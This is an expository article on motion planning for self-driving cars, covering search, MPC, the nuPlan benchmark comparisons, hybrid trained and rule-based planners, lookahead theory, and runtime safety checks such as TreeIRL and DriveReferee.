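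In 100 milliseconds the computer could check 100,000 sequences, enough to cover every sequence of four actions but not of five. Those four actions span two seconds, but a car at 20 m/s that brakes at 3 m/s² needs almost seven seconds to stop. A computer 15 times as fast would extend the search by only one half-second step.

Pruning reduces the work by dropping a sequence of actions as soon as it can't lead to the best plan. If the first three actions end in a collision, the planner can drop all 171 million ways of continuing. It can also drop a partial sequence whose cost already exceeds that of a complete plan, if later actions can't reduce the total. The amount of work saved depends on the scene, so the computing time is hard to predict.

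Many sequences bring the car to almost the same position and speed at the same time. The best continuation from there is the same for all of them, so graph search keeps only the best sequence leading to that point. Suppose the planner fixes the path first, which leaves five possible accelerations at each of ten steps, or 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) sequences. It then divides 100 metres of path into one-metre cells and speeds up to 20 m/s into steps of 1 m/s. That makes 2,000 cells at each step, with five accelerations to try from each. Over ten steps the planner checks 100,000 transitions, which takes roughly the available tenth of a second instead of a week.

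This saving can make the plan worse. Because the path is fixed first, the speed search can only choose speeds along that path, even where another path would have avoided a long wait. The grid also groups slightly different states into the same cell, so the answer is only the best one on the grid, and the resulting drive may be rather jerky.

The A\* algorithm saves more work by exploring the most promising partial plans first. It ranks each one by its cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, A\* still finds the lowest-cost plan on the grid. Look (2026) built and tested sixteen textbook planners in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*. Some use A\* on a half-metre grid to find a path for the centre of the car. Others use hybrid A\*, which also tracks the car's heading and joins positions with short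 arcs that a car can drive.

Planners can also generate only a limited number of whole trajectories, as PDM-Closed does. A lattice planner draws smooth curves from the car's current motion to several lateral positions and end speeds. RRT\*, another common method, grows a tree of paths from random points and reconnects its branches whenever it finds a better link. Checking a fixed set of samples takes about the same time in every scene, but the planner misses any trajectory between or beyond them. PDM-Closed never changes lanes, because none of its 15 candidates does. It also waits behind a parked van if passing requires a sideways shift of 1.5 metres.

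### Model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) usually avoids listing candidates and treats the plan as a set of unknown numbers to solve for. Its problem is the one that Hu and colleagues write down for planning in general, with the starting state made explicit and a condition on where the plan may end:

minimise J(x₁, u₁) + … + J(xₙ₋₁, uₙ₋₁) + F(xₙ)

subject to

- x₁ = the state just measured
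- xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ)
- every xᵢ and uᵢ within its limits
- every xᵢ in the space that other road users are predicted to leave free at that moment
- xₙ in E, a set of acceptable end states

As before, J is the cost of each step, F the cost of the final state, and f the model of motion. The last line is the terminal condition, which is needed because a plan covers only a few seconds. Suppose a two-second plan meets every other constraint but ends with the car at 20 m/s, five metres behind a lorry at 5 m/s. The car will hit the lorry a third of a second after the plan ends.

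Engineers can rule this out by putting into E only states from which the car could still stop in time. If both vehicles can brake at 8 m/s² and the gap g must never fall below two metres, the condition, ignoring any reaction delay, is

g ≥ 2 + (v² − w²)/16

where v is the speed of the car and w that of the lorry. At these speeds g would have to be at least 25 metres, so the solver has to find a plan that brakes earlier. Conditions of this type are also the starting point for many safety proofs about MPC.

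A three-second plan with ten steps a second has 60 unknowns, an acceleration and a steering angle for each step. With just three possible values for each unknown, a full grid would have about 4 × 10²⁸ combinations. A gradient-based solver instead starts from a complete guess, such as light braking throughout, and repeatedly adjusts all 60 numbers together until no small change lowers the cost. Training programs adjust a network's parameters in the same way, but the network keeps the result for life, while an MPC planner discards most of its plan a tenth of a second later.

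The solver searches only near its starting guess, so it can miss a better plan that is very different. Suppose a parked car is in the lane, with a tight gap to its right and plenty of room to its left. If the starting guess passes on the right, the solver will improve that plan but won't reach the better one on the left, because every plan in between hits the parked car. It has stopped in a local minimum, a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall. Look's optimising planner reduces this risk by starting from several guesses, including paths shifted to the left and right and one that only brakes. It keeps the best-scoring collision-free result, but it has to solve the problem several times.

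### Tesla's search and corridor

Tesla's planner in 2021 used a coarse search to avoid local minima and a gradient method to handle the large number of unknowns. In one example from Tesla's engineers, the car had to make two lane changes before a left turn. It could change lanes early but brake harshly, or accelerate past the neighbouring cars and change lanes later, at the risk of missing the turn. The planner simulated thousands of such manoeuvres using simple physical models and chose one based on safety, comfort and how easily the car could make the turn.

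The chosen manoeuvre defined a corridor of free space. Inside the corridor the problem was convex, which means, roughly, that it had no separate local minima where a gradient method could get stuck. Such a method could therefore smooth a trajectory covering about ten seconds, reducing travel time, closeness to obstacles, sideways acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The weak point of such a design is the first stage, because smoothing cannot move the car out of a badly chosen corridor.

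Tesla also ran the planner for every relevant vehicle nearby to predict what each might do. On a narrow street lined with parked cars, the software modeled two possible futures, one in which an oncoming driver gave way and one in which the driver didn't. The Tesla began to pull over, then carried on when the other car's motion showed that it was giving way.

Tesla has since replaced this planner with an end-to-end network. Its engineers had said in 2021 that solving such problems while driving would be very hard in less orderly traffic, and they were testing a trained network to guide the search.

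### Late, impossible and mistaken plans

An optimiser may finish quickly in one scene and need many times as long in the next, and at 20 m/s the car travels two metres for every 100 milliseconds that a plan is late. Engineers therefore limit the computation time and decide in advance what the car does when the limit is reached. It can use the best plan found so far, if that plan meets the constraints, or continue with the rest of the previous plan, which is based on older measurements. Software and hardware heavily affect how tight the deadline is. PDM-Closed took 91 milliseconds per cycle in 2023. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.4 seconds of computing for a scenario of about 150 cycles, or roughly 9 milliseconds per cycle.

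Sometimes no acceptable plan exists. Suppose a car doing 10 m/s cuts in five metres ahead of one doing 20 m/s. Even braking at 8 m/s², the rear car needs to close 6.25 metres before it matches the other's speed. Without room to swerve, no plan can satisfy the constraints, and a solver that enforces them strictly returns no plan just when the car should be braking hard. Engineers can replace the collision constraint with a large penalty, so that the solver returns the least bad plan. If the penalty is too small, though, the solver may accept a slight collision in exchange for a smoother ride.

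The car can instead fall back on a fixed emergency manoeuvre. Le Large and colleagues ran PDM-Closed alongside a trained planner and checked both planners' proposals for predicted collisions. Both proposals failed the check in 197 of 166,806 time steps, and the car then braked in a straight line at 8 m/s².

Wrong predictions are harder to notice, because the planner still returns a plan that looks sound. The constant-speed forecast leaves out how other drivers respond to the car, so in dense traffic it predicts that every gap in the next lane will stay closed, even if a driver there would let the car in. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tested PDM-Closed in eight types of simulated traffic and found that it did worst among very cautious drivers, who blocked its way while giving way to others.

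Finally, the planner may minimize a cost function that doesn't describe good driving. Look's path searches cut corners through the oncoming lane because their cost function didn't penalize it. Another of his planners, which searches only over speeds, had cost weights tuned on recordings of human driving. When he moved it unchanged to a simulator where each run begins at walking pace, it barely accelerated and covered little of the route. An engineer can quickly find and change a weight like that, but only after seeing the behaviour.

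### The 2023 nuPlan comparison

Because classical planners can fail in so many ways, many researchers expected trained planners to do better in varied traffic. They had little evidence either way until nuPlan, a dataset and simulator that Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) describe in *Towards learning-based planning*. For the dataset, the self-driving company Motional recorded 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The simulator starts from a recorded moment, gives the planner an accurate scene state and map, and lets it drive for 15 seconds. The other vehicles either replay their recorded motion regardless of what the planner does or react to it using IDM.

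The score for each scenario multiplies a weighted average by a set of penalties. Causing a collision with a vehicle, leaving the road or making no progress reduces the score to zero. The average weights time to collision at 5, progress at 5, the speed limit at 4 and comfort at 2, so a drive that fails on comfort but is otherwise faultless would score 14/16, or 87.5 out of 100.

Dauner and colleagues selected 1,118 scenarios of 14 types, now known as Val14, and used them to compare their planner with three trained planners and plain IDM. The open-loop column measures how closely each planner's trajectory matches the human driver's.

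| Planner | Method | Reactive traffic | Replayed traffic | Open-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Trained network | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| GC-PGP | Trained network | 55 | 59 | 83 |
| PlanCNN | Trained network | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| IDM | One written formula | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | 15 scored IDM candidates | 92 | 93 | 42 |

A car-following formula more than twenty years old beat every trained planner in closed loop, and choosing among 15 versions of it added at least 15 points. The open-loop scores nearly reversed this ranking. Dauner and colleagues also trained a small network whose only inputs were the centreline and the car's own motion, with no information about other road users. It had the best open-loop score of any planner, 86, but drove badly, scoring 54 in reactive traffic.

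The entry that placed first among 25 teams in the 2023 nuPlan challenge combined a classical planner with a neural network. The network adjusted only the part of the plan more than two seconds ahead, which the simulator's controller never uses. It therefore improved the score for open-loop accuracy, which counted for a third of the result, without affecting how the car drove.

The comparison favoured PDM-Closed in some respects. Karnchanachari and colleagues point out that reactive traffic driven by IDM may give an unfair advantage to a planner based on IDM. This can't explain PDM-Closed's score of 93 in replayed traffic, where no other vehicle uses IDM. A more serious problem is that PDM-Closed chooses among its candidates using a score closely modelled on nuPlan's own. Look's results suggest that this isn't the main reason for its success either. His best lattice planner scored 90 in both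 kinds of traffic using its own cost function, although he had tuned the function's weights against the official score on 84 training scenarios.

The biggest limitation is that nuPlan gives planners an accurate scene state, with no missed pedestrians or misplaced lorries, so the result shows that written rules could plan well from correct information. Another limitation is that all three trained planners learned by imitation, the method most exposed to compounding errors.

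### Trained planners since 2023

Newer trained planners have closed most of the gap with PDM-Closed, and some have overtaken it. *CaRL* (2025) describes one trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, and notes that imitation planners still score lower when traffic reacts. Diffusion Planner and FlowDrive, two generative networks trained on human driving, both show this drop. Mosaic, a system by Le Large and colleagues, combines trained and rule-based planning. It takes proposals from PDM-Closed and from FlowDrive\*, a version of FlowDrive with rule-based selection, and picks the better one at each step.

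The table shows their figures; those for CaRL come from Look. The last column shows results on interPlan, a set of 80 harder scenarios with crashed cars, roadworks and jaywalkers.

| Planner | Method | Val14, replayed | Val14, reactive | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Written rules | 92.8 | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 82.4 | 24.7 |
| FlowDrive | Imitation | 91.2 | 85.4 | 37.0 |
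| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 90.6 | – |
| GIGAFLOW | Self-play | – | 93.8 | – |
| FlowDrive\* | Imitation with rules | 94.8 | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| Mosaic | PDM-Closed and FlowDrive\* | 95.6 | 94.2 | 54.1 |

*TerraZero* (July 2026) reports the first fully trained policy to lead on both Val14 and interPlan. It used no human demonstrations and no backup planner, though its training maps included nuPlan's four cities. The margins on ordinary scenarios are small. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) reports an average score of 85.6 over six nuPlan settings for a recent planner built on a generative network, against 84.5 for PDM-Closed.

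Val14 can no longer distinguish between good planners. The recorded human drives score only 93.5 when the simulator replays them, so several systems in the table outscore the human drivers. Distelzweig and colleagues show that a planner can get a near-perfect score just by following the lane and checking for collisions. A higher score also doesn't always mean a better ride. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) reports a planner whose nuPlan score and peak jerk both rose with reinforcement training.

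Scores differ more on the harder sets, but the choice of scenarios affects the ranking. On Test14-hard, PDM-Closed drops to 65.1 in replayed traffic, while Diffusion Planner scores 76.0. However, researchers chose the scenarios in this set because PDM-Closed handles them badly, and Look's lattice planner scored 75.3 on it. The low score therefore reflects a weakness in PDM-Closed more than in written planners generally.

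The realism of reactive traffic is also in doubt. Dauner and colleagues consider IDM traffic unrealistically passive, whereas Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, find it uncooperative at junctions. They replace it with trained traffic that behaves more like recorded drivers, and conclude that realistic traffic shows the strengths of trained planners more clearly.

Distelzweig and colleagues tested planners in eight kinds of traffic, using two new sets of 1,000 scenarios from Waymo's recordings. On the interactive set, with IDM traffic, PDM-Closed scored 24 and a self-play policy scored 45. The self-play policy also led in the other seven kinds of traffic. On the random set, each planner led in four of the eight. The interactive set was bound to be hard for PDM-Closed, because the formula used to select the set favours scenarios that need a turn or a lane change, and a car that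 doesn't reach its goal scores zero, though real trips do require lane changes. The self-play policy caused far more collisions among unfamiliar drivers than among copies of itself.

A combined planner that used PDM-Closed until all 15 candidates scored zero, then switched to the self-play policy, did best in most of these tests. It scored 57 on the interactive set with IDM traffic. Mosaic's results on interPlan also suggest that combining planners helps. With a shared collision check, PDM-Closed scored about 61 in medium and heavy traffic, against about 40 for FlowDrive\*. When the car had to overtake a parked vehicle, PDM-Closed scored 9 and FlowDrive\* scored 27.

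In all these comparisons, the planners receive a correct scene state. On NAVSIM, a test for planners that work from sensor data, *CLOVER* (2026) reports a score of 94.5 for its trained planner and 89.1 for PDM-Closed. NAVSIM scores a single four-second plan among vehicles that don't react, so it reveals little about errors that build up. Trained planners are improving quickly on its harder set. CLOVER's 48.3 matched the best reported result in May 2026, and *TerraTransfer++* (2026) reached 59.4 by October.

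Look tested whether textbook planners need perfect information by giving them the output of a trained perception system. He replaced the planner in UniAD, an end-to-end network from 2023, and left its perception unchanged. In HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator with realistic camera images, UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 out of 100. Nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher, and the best, hybrid A\* followed by gradient optimisation, scored 41.8. With its own planner, UniAD hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of those runs, the best textbook planner finished the route with the same perception, so the trained planner caused those crashes.

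UniAD is no longer a strong baseline, and WA-JEPA, a trained model from 2026, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. The textbook planner's advantage also depended on good forecasts. It scored about 18 points higher than UniAD's planner when the obstacle was a stationary or oncoming car. It had no advantage when another car steered straight at the planner's car, because UniAD's forecasts didn't predict the turn.

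## Dividing the work between training and driving

A classical planner solves nearly the same problem over and over during a trip and discards most of each answer. Engineers can do much of this work beforehand. The simplest way is to store the planner's answers, as in the braking table. They can also train a network to produce the answers directly, or to estimate the cost of what follows the end of a plan so that the planner doesn't have to look as far ahead. All of these methods save computing time during the trip, but they differ in what engineers can check.

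### Precomputed tables and explicit MPC

The braking table had three variables, and a planner that also steers needs more. Suppose it uses the car's speed, heading and sideways position, plus the gap to one other car and that car's speed and sideways position. With 50 grid points for each of the six variables, the table would have 50⁶, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁰, entries. At four bytes each, they would fill about 62 gigabytes. If the planner needed 10 milliseconds per entry, one processor would take five years to compute them all.

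Explicit MPC does not need the grid. *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) explains that when the constraints are linear and the cost is quadratic, the exact solution is a collection of linear formulas, each valid in its own region of the state space. Engineers compute the regions and formulas in advance. On the road, the computer finds the region that contains the current state and evaluates that region's formula.

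For example, let x be the car's sideways distance from the lane centre in metres, and let each control step move the car sideways by u, so that x′ = x + u. The planner looks one step ahead and minimises x² + u² + (x + u)², and u can't exceed half a metre in either direction. Without that limit, the best choice is u = −x/2. The complete controller is therefore:

- u = 0.5 if x is below −1
- u = −x/2 if x is between −1 and 1
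- u = −0.5 if x is above 1

These three lines give exactly the optimiser's answer for every possible x, and an engineer can check them all in a minute.

Larger problems lose this advantage because each combination of limits that apply during the plan can need its own region. In a 30-step plan with one control, the control at each step can be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between. That allows up to 3³⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁴, combinations, though most of them never occur. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) notes that the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of state variables and constraints. Explicit MPC is therefore better suited to small problems with short plans, such as lane keeping, than to busy junctions.

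Engineers can also precompute only the hardest part of the online problem. *Learning-Based Model Predictive Control for Piecewise Affine Systems with Feasibility Guarantees* (Mallick, Dabiri and De Schutter, 2024) studies systems that follow different linear rules in different regions, roughly as a tyre behaves differently when it grips and when it slides. The slow part of controlling these systems online is choosing the sequence of regions to pass through. A trained policy makes that choice, and an optimiser on the vehicle solves the much easier problem that remains. The paper also gives a condition that engineers can verify during training. If it holds, the remaining problem always has a solution.

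### Training a network to replace the optimiser

A network can store a controller more compactly than a long list of regions, as *Efficient representation and approximation of model predictive control laws via deep learning* (2018) proposes. Many networks consist of units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network also computes a linear formula in each of many regions. Writing r for one of these units, the controller above is exactly

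u = 0.5 − 0.5 r(x + 1) + 0.5 r(x − 1)

For a realistic problem, engineers train the network on the optimiser's answers instead of writing it down like this, and the result is only approximately right.

In *Learning Deep Neural Network Control Policies for Agile Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2017), Pan, Cheng and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate an MPC planner, using a one-fifth-scale car on a dirt track about 30 metres long. The planner looked two seconds ahead and relied on positioning and motion sensors costing more than $6,000. The network had to produce the same steering and throttle from one camera and the wheel speeds, with sensors costing under $500.

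The network completed 69% of its one-minute runs on average when it was trained on 12,000 samples recorded only from the expert's driving. It completed 100% when trained on the same number of samples collected with DAgger, in which the expert also labels situations that the network gets into. Its average speed was then 6.07 metres per second, compared with 6.05 for the expert. Each figure is an average of only three runs on a track with no other traffic, but the theory of compounding errors predicts this difference between the two training methods.

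Engineers can also train networks without examples from the expert. In *Integrated Decision and Control*, Guan, Ren and colleagues (2021) trained them directly on the optimiser's problem. Their system draws several candidate paths through a junction. A conventional planner would solve a separate MPC problem for every path, with up to hundreds of variables and thousands of constraints. Guan and colleagues instead trained a policy network to minimise the same cost under the same motion model, and increased the penalty for breaking constraints as training went on. They also trained a value network to estimate the total cost of following each path. On the road, the value network picks the path and the policy network supplies the steering and acceleration.

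In their comparison, the networks chose the same path as MPC and gave similar commands in under 10 milliseconds, while MPC took 1,000. The system had no collisions in 100 simulated crossings. A policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward for crossing safely and a penalty for crashing, had 31 collisions. The team also drove a real car through a real junction nine times, but the surrounding traffic was simulated.

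An optimiser that enforces constraints checks each plan against them before returning it. The trained policy has only learned to satisfy the constraints in states that came up during training, and Guan and colleagues state that it has no strict safety guarantee. They therefore also run a small optimisation on the car, which changes the policy's command if that command would break a constraint within the next half second.

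A network that approximates an optimiser has an advantage over one that copies people, because engineers can check its output against a known answer. They can run the slow optimiser offline on any state they choose and measure the network's error there. They can't be certain of its error in states they didn't test.

### Bertsekas's account of lookahead

A planner can also keep its search but stop it early and use a trained value function for everything after that point. Dimitri Bertsekas, a control theorist, has worked out why this can be so effective. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, starts from the equation that defines the best possible cost V from any state x:

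V(x) = minimum over u of [J(x, u) + V(f(x, u))]

As before, J is the cost of one step and f is the model of motion. If engineers knew V exactly, the car would need to look only one step ahead. They don't, so they replace V on the right-hand side with a trained estimate, and the car's computer does the minimisation. With more than one step of lookahead, this is MPC with the trained estimate as its terminal cost.

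Take x′ = x + u again, now with no limit on u and a cost of x² + u² at every step for ever. The best total cost has the form Kx². If the cost after the next step has coefficient K, the planner minimises

x² + u² + K(x + u)²

The best choice is u = −Kx/(1 + K), and the minimum is h(K)x², where

h(K) = 1 + K/(1 + K)

The true coefficient has to satisfy K = h(K), which simplifies to K² − K − 1 = 0. Its positive solution is 1.618.

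Suppose training has produced an estimate of K = 3, which is 85% too high. One-step lookahead then gives u = −0.75x, so each step leaves the car at a quarter of its previous distance from the lane centre. The cost of the current step is 1.5625x², and the cost of each later step is a sixteenth of the one before. The total is 1.5625x²/(1 − 1/16), or 1.667x², which is only 3% above the lowest possible cost despite the error in the estimate.

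With two steps of lookahead, the planner in effect replaces 3 with h(3) = 1.75 before it chooses the first control.

| Planner | Coefficient behind the first control | First control | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step lookahead | 3 | −0.750x | 1.667x² |
| Two-step lookahead | 1.75 | −0.636x | 1.619x² |
| Best possible | 1.618 | −0.618x | 1.618x² |

The errors shrink this quickly because the lookahead does the same calculation as Newton's method, which solves an equation by following tangents. To solve K = h(K) from a guess of 3, Newton's method replaces the curve h with its tangent at 3, which is 1.75 + (K − 3)/16. Setting K equal to this tangent gives K = 1.667, which is also the cost of the one-step policy. Close to the solution, each Newton step roughly squares the error. Bertsekas shows that the link between lookahead and Newton's method extends far beyond this example.

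A bad enough estimate still does harm. If training had returned K = 0, which means nothing after the next step matters, one-step lookahead would choose u = 0. The car would stay off-centre forever, at infinite total cost. Two-step lookahead from the same estimate gives u = −0.5x and a total cost of 1.667x². Longer lookahead tolerates worse estimates, which is useful when nobody knows how good the trained estimate is in an unusual scene.

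An older kind of guarantee is much weaker. *Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control (MPC)* (Bertsekas, 2025) gives a general bound on the policy's excess cost as a multiple of the largest error in the estimate. The multiple is 2γⁿ/(1 − γ) for n steps of lookahead and a discount γ. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, the multiple falls below 1 only when the planner looks at least about 53 seconds ahead. Real planners look five or ten seconds ahead, so the bound is almost useless for them.

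Bertsekas's main example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. Its trained network can suggest a move instantly, but the program searches many moves ahead before it plays, which makes it play far better. He concludes that the online step largely determines the quality of play and that offline training has a secondary role. This conclusion is too strong for driving, because the GIGAFLOW policy drives well without search and a driving planner can rarely do the exact minimisation that the argument assumes.

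### What happens when the motion model is wrong

The calculation also assumes that f is correct. This is true in chess, where the rules determine the position after each move. In driving, f is only approximate because it has to account for tyres, wind and other drivers.

A moderate error in f can be harmless. If the road is slippery and each command moves the car only half as far as the model predicts, the two-step policy costs 2.63x², compared with 2.56x² for the best policy on that road. But if each command moved the car four times as far as predicted, the same policy would overshoot the lane centre, and the car's distance from the centre would grow by about 55% per step. Looking further ahead wouldn't help, because the planner would only get closer to the best policy for the wrong model. Bertsekas suggests re-estimating the model during operation, which can work for tyres but is harder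 for the intentions of an approaching driver.

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) shows how a bad model can harm a search, using a small simulated task unrelated to driving. A planner that looked three steps ahead with an exact program of the task scored 7.5, the same as when it planned with the task itself. A simple rule with no lookahead scored 5.0, and random actions scored 3.8. When a language model predicted the next states, the planner scored 0, worse than random actions. Part of that failure may come from replies that the software couldn't read, and the planner was limited to two steps of lookahead in that case.

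The trained estimate also has to suit the planner. In *Soft MPCritic* (2026), the planner runs during training as well, and the costs it computes become the targets for its value function.

### Tesla's parking demonstration

A trained estimate can also guide a search by indicating which partial plans are worth exploring further. In 2021 Tesla's engineers demonstrated this on a car park with kerbs, parked cars and cones. Their baseline was an A\* search guided by an untrained estimate, the straight-line distance to the parking space. The search headed directly for the space, ran into obstacles, backed up and tried again. It examined 400,000 nodes, or partial plans, before reaching the space.

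Adding a navigation route to the estimate cut the search to 22,000 nodes, but it still detected each cone only by running into it. Tesla then combined a network that took in the whole scene with Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero also uses. That search needed 288 nodes, about 76 times fewer than with the navigation route.

The comparison covers one parking problem, chosen by the company, and the search method changed along with the guide. Searching fewer nodes also doesn't necessarily take less time. If a plain node takes a microsecond and a node that needs the network takes a millisecond, 22,000 plain nodes take 22 milliseconds, while 288 nodes that need the network take 288 milliseconds.

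The guide also affects what engineers can prove. When the search minimizes distance, a straight-line estimate is never too high, so A\* is guaranteed to find the shortest plan on the grid. A trained estimate may be too high in places, and then the search can return a worse plan or take far too long. But if a written rule still tests each motion for collisions, a bad guide can't make a colliding plan pass, so engineers can let a network direct the search without relying on it to rule out collisions.

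### TreeIRL on the road

When Motional, the company behind the nuPlan data, built a tree-search planner for real cars, the time a trained guide takes was a problem. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that controls only the car's speed along its lane. It can choose one of five rates of change in acceleration every half second for eight seconds, so there are 5¹⁶, or about 150 billion, possible sequences.

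Monte Carlo tree search tries a few hundred of the possible futures. In each round, the program works down the tree of futures it has built so far, favouring actions that have scored well or that it has rarely tried. It adds one new state, estimates the outcome from there, and updates the average score of every action along the path. Performance stopped improving at about 400 rounds.

Tomov and colleagues trained a small policy to guide this search, then left it out of the final planner. When the policy also simulated the outcome from each new state, a planning cycle took between 0.57 and 0.91 seconds, but the car needed a new plan every 0.1 seconds. Faster ways of using the trained networks met this deadline but made the car too cautious. The network's input described only the car itself and the vehicle ahead, so the network couldn't account for a vehicle about to cut in from the next lane.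 When the Intelligent Driver Model replaced the network, a cycle took 10 milliseconds.

In the last stage, the search passes its 100 most promising trajectories to a trained network that scores how human each one looks. The network learned to do this from 1,360 hours of human driving by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a score from people's choices. The hand-written reward and the search deal mostly with safety and progress, while the trained score deals mostly with comfort.

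Tomov and colleagues compared TreeIRL with three other planners. One used the same search without the trained score. Another, an earlier Motional planner called DriveIRL, used a network to choose from a fixed list of trajectories. The third, DriveIRL-Safe, did the same after removing trajectories that seemed likely to end in a collision.

| Planner | Source of trajectories | Final choice | Collisions in 134 hard cut-ins | Road miles | Miles per safety takeover |
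|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTS | Tree search | Search result | 31% | 115.8 | 7.7 |
| DriveIRL | Fixed list | Trained score | 34% | 64.3 | 1.4 |
| DriveIRL-Safe | Fixed list with collision filter | Trained score | 16% | 87.9 | 6.8 |
| TreeIRL | Tree search | Trained score | 19% | 268.4 | 17.9 |

In simulation, the four planners performed almost equally across all 7,051 nuPlan scenarios, with at-fault collisions in about 1%. They differed only in the hard cases, where another vehicle suddenly cut in close ahead. In those cases, the collision filter did slightly better than TreeIRL but gave a rougher ride.

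The public-road tests in Las Vegas covered more than 500 miles, and TreeIRL drove half of them. Its safety driver took over about 15 times, four times because of traffic lights and never because of a cut-in or the car ahead. The plain search also had about 15 takeovers, in less than half the distance. These counts are small, and each takeover depended on a driver's judgment. The team later simulated what would have happened without the takeovers, and many of the cases did not end in a collision.

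TreeIRL beat both the search alone and the trained score alone, which supports combining search and training for following a lane. The results don't cover lane changes. Tomov and colleagues expect that adding steering would require too many search rounds with a simple guide, so the search may again need a trained guide.

### DriveReferee: the same check in two places

TreeIRL's designers ran experiments to decide where to put the trained part. In September 2026, Yu, Parikh and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison in *DriveReferee*. They measured the value of one written safety check when used during training, during driving and during both.

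The driving model is a world-action model, a network that generates a short video of the future together with the car's trajectory. It learns by imitation and can produce several different trajectories for one scene. The check, called a referee, has no trained parts. It simulates how the car would follow a trajectory and, at each moment, places a point at each corner of the car and one in the centre. It then looks these points up on a map of the drivable area and the space that other vehicles occupy. It outputs the number of moments when any point is off the road or inside a vehicle, along with the smallest clearance.

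In training, the check used the true map from the dataset's labels. The model generated five trajectories for each scene. Yu and colleagues kept the scenes where some passed and some failed, and formed a pair from each. Training needed only 462 pairs. Each pair contained the passing trajectory with the most clearance, marked as preferred, and the failing trajectory closest to the human driver's, so that the model had to learn the difference between a safe trajectory and a similar unsafe one.

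The car has no true map while driving, so a separate network predicts one from the front camera. The computer checks the model's first trajectory on the predicted map. If that trajectory fails or has 0.4 metres of clearance or less, the model generates a second, and the car follows it only if it scores better by a set margin. This happened in about a third of the scenes.

Yu and colleagues tested each arrangement on 12,146 scenes from NAVSIM, using its extended score out of 100. The imitation-only model scored 90.69.

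| Use of the check | Change in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| In training | +0.92 | 0.71 to 1.13 |
| During driving, without the extra training | +0.30 | 0.18 to 0.42 |
| Added during driving, after the extra training | −0.04 | −0.12 to 0.04 |
| Added during driving with a perfect map, after the extra training | +0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 |

The first two rows show changes from the imitation-only model, and the last two show what the check added to the model that had already trained with it. Training had some advantages over the check on the car, because it used the true map and could improve every trajectory the model generated, while the check could only choose between two. Without the extra training, that choice corrected a serious safety failure in 53 scenes and caused one in 9. The imitation-only model had scored zero in 1,060 scenes, so most of its failures remained. Yu and colleagues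 attribute the errors left after training mainly to the predicted map. Their last row suggests that having only two trajectories to compare also limited the check, since even a perfect map added only 0.08 points.

They also tested whether a network should learn to judge trajectories. They trained one on 66,385 labelled trajectories and gave it the same predicted map as the written check. The difference in score was −0.01, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.14, and the two chose the same trajectory in 83% of scenes. Networks that judged trajectories directly from camera features gained 0.23 and 0.26 points, compared with 0.30 for the written check. Once a system has a map, training a network to decide whether two shapes overlap seems to gain nothing, and engineers can't read the network's rule as they can the written check.

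### Why an equal score isn't an equal guarantee

After training, the model scored 91.61 without the check and 91.56 with it. A team that looked only at the benchmark might reasonably remove the check to save computing time.

But NAVSIM can't test much of what engineers might want to check. Each test uses a single four-second plan among vehicles that don't react to it, so engineers can't see whether a slightly bad trajectory would lead to a worse scene and then to a crash. NAVSIM also has few scenes relative to how rare serious accidents are. A test of 12,146 scenes would most likely miss a dangerous fault in the trained model that appeared once in 100,000 scenes.

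Using the check only in training makes safe trajectories more likely overall, but engineers can't say that any particular trajectory passed it, because the car doesn't run the check. If the car does run it, engineers can say whether the five points of each trajectory stayed clear, given the map and the model of motion, even in scenes unlike anything in the training data.

That statement is conditional, and DriveReferee's version of it is fairly weak. Even with the true map, the check missed 37% of the drivable-area violations and 21% of the collisions that the official evaluator found in a set of difficult scenes. One reason is its coarse geometry. The corners of a car's front bumper are almost two metres apart, so the check can miss a narrow obstacle between them. It also doesn't check traffic lights or lane direction. It ranks trajectories without vetoing any, so if both fail, the car still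 follows one.

An engineer who wanted a guarantee would have to add an action for that case, such as emergency braking. Deployed runtime checks need this kind of fallback. DriveReferee's result is best read as evidence about average performance, on which training performed clearly better. It doesn't show that a check on the car is redundant.

### Trained models that compute more during the drive

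The systems discussed so far move work onto the car by running a written procedure there. Many recent systems instead have the car run a trained model for longer, and the extra computation is as hard to read as the model itself.

Some of these models, such as Nvidia's Alpamayo 1, write out their reasoning before they choose a trajectory. Each extra word takes more computation. A model might write that there is a pedestrian near the kerb and that the car should therefore slow down. An engineer can read that sentence, but the trajectory may not depend on it. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) investigates where facts from a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, have to enter a fixed planner to affect its output.

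Other systems search with a world model, a network trained to predict how a scene will develop if the car takes certain actions. For every decision, *SAFER* (2026) uses one to score 270 possible action sequences, each 1.6 seconds long. This requires predicting 4,320 moments and takes about 23 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with 6 milliseconds for its policy without the search.

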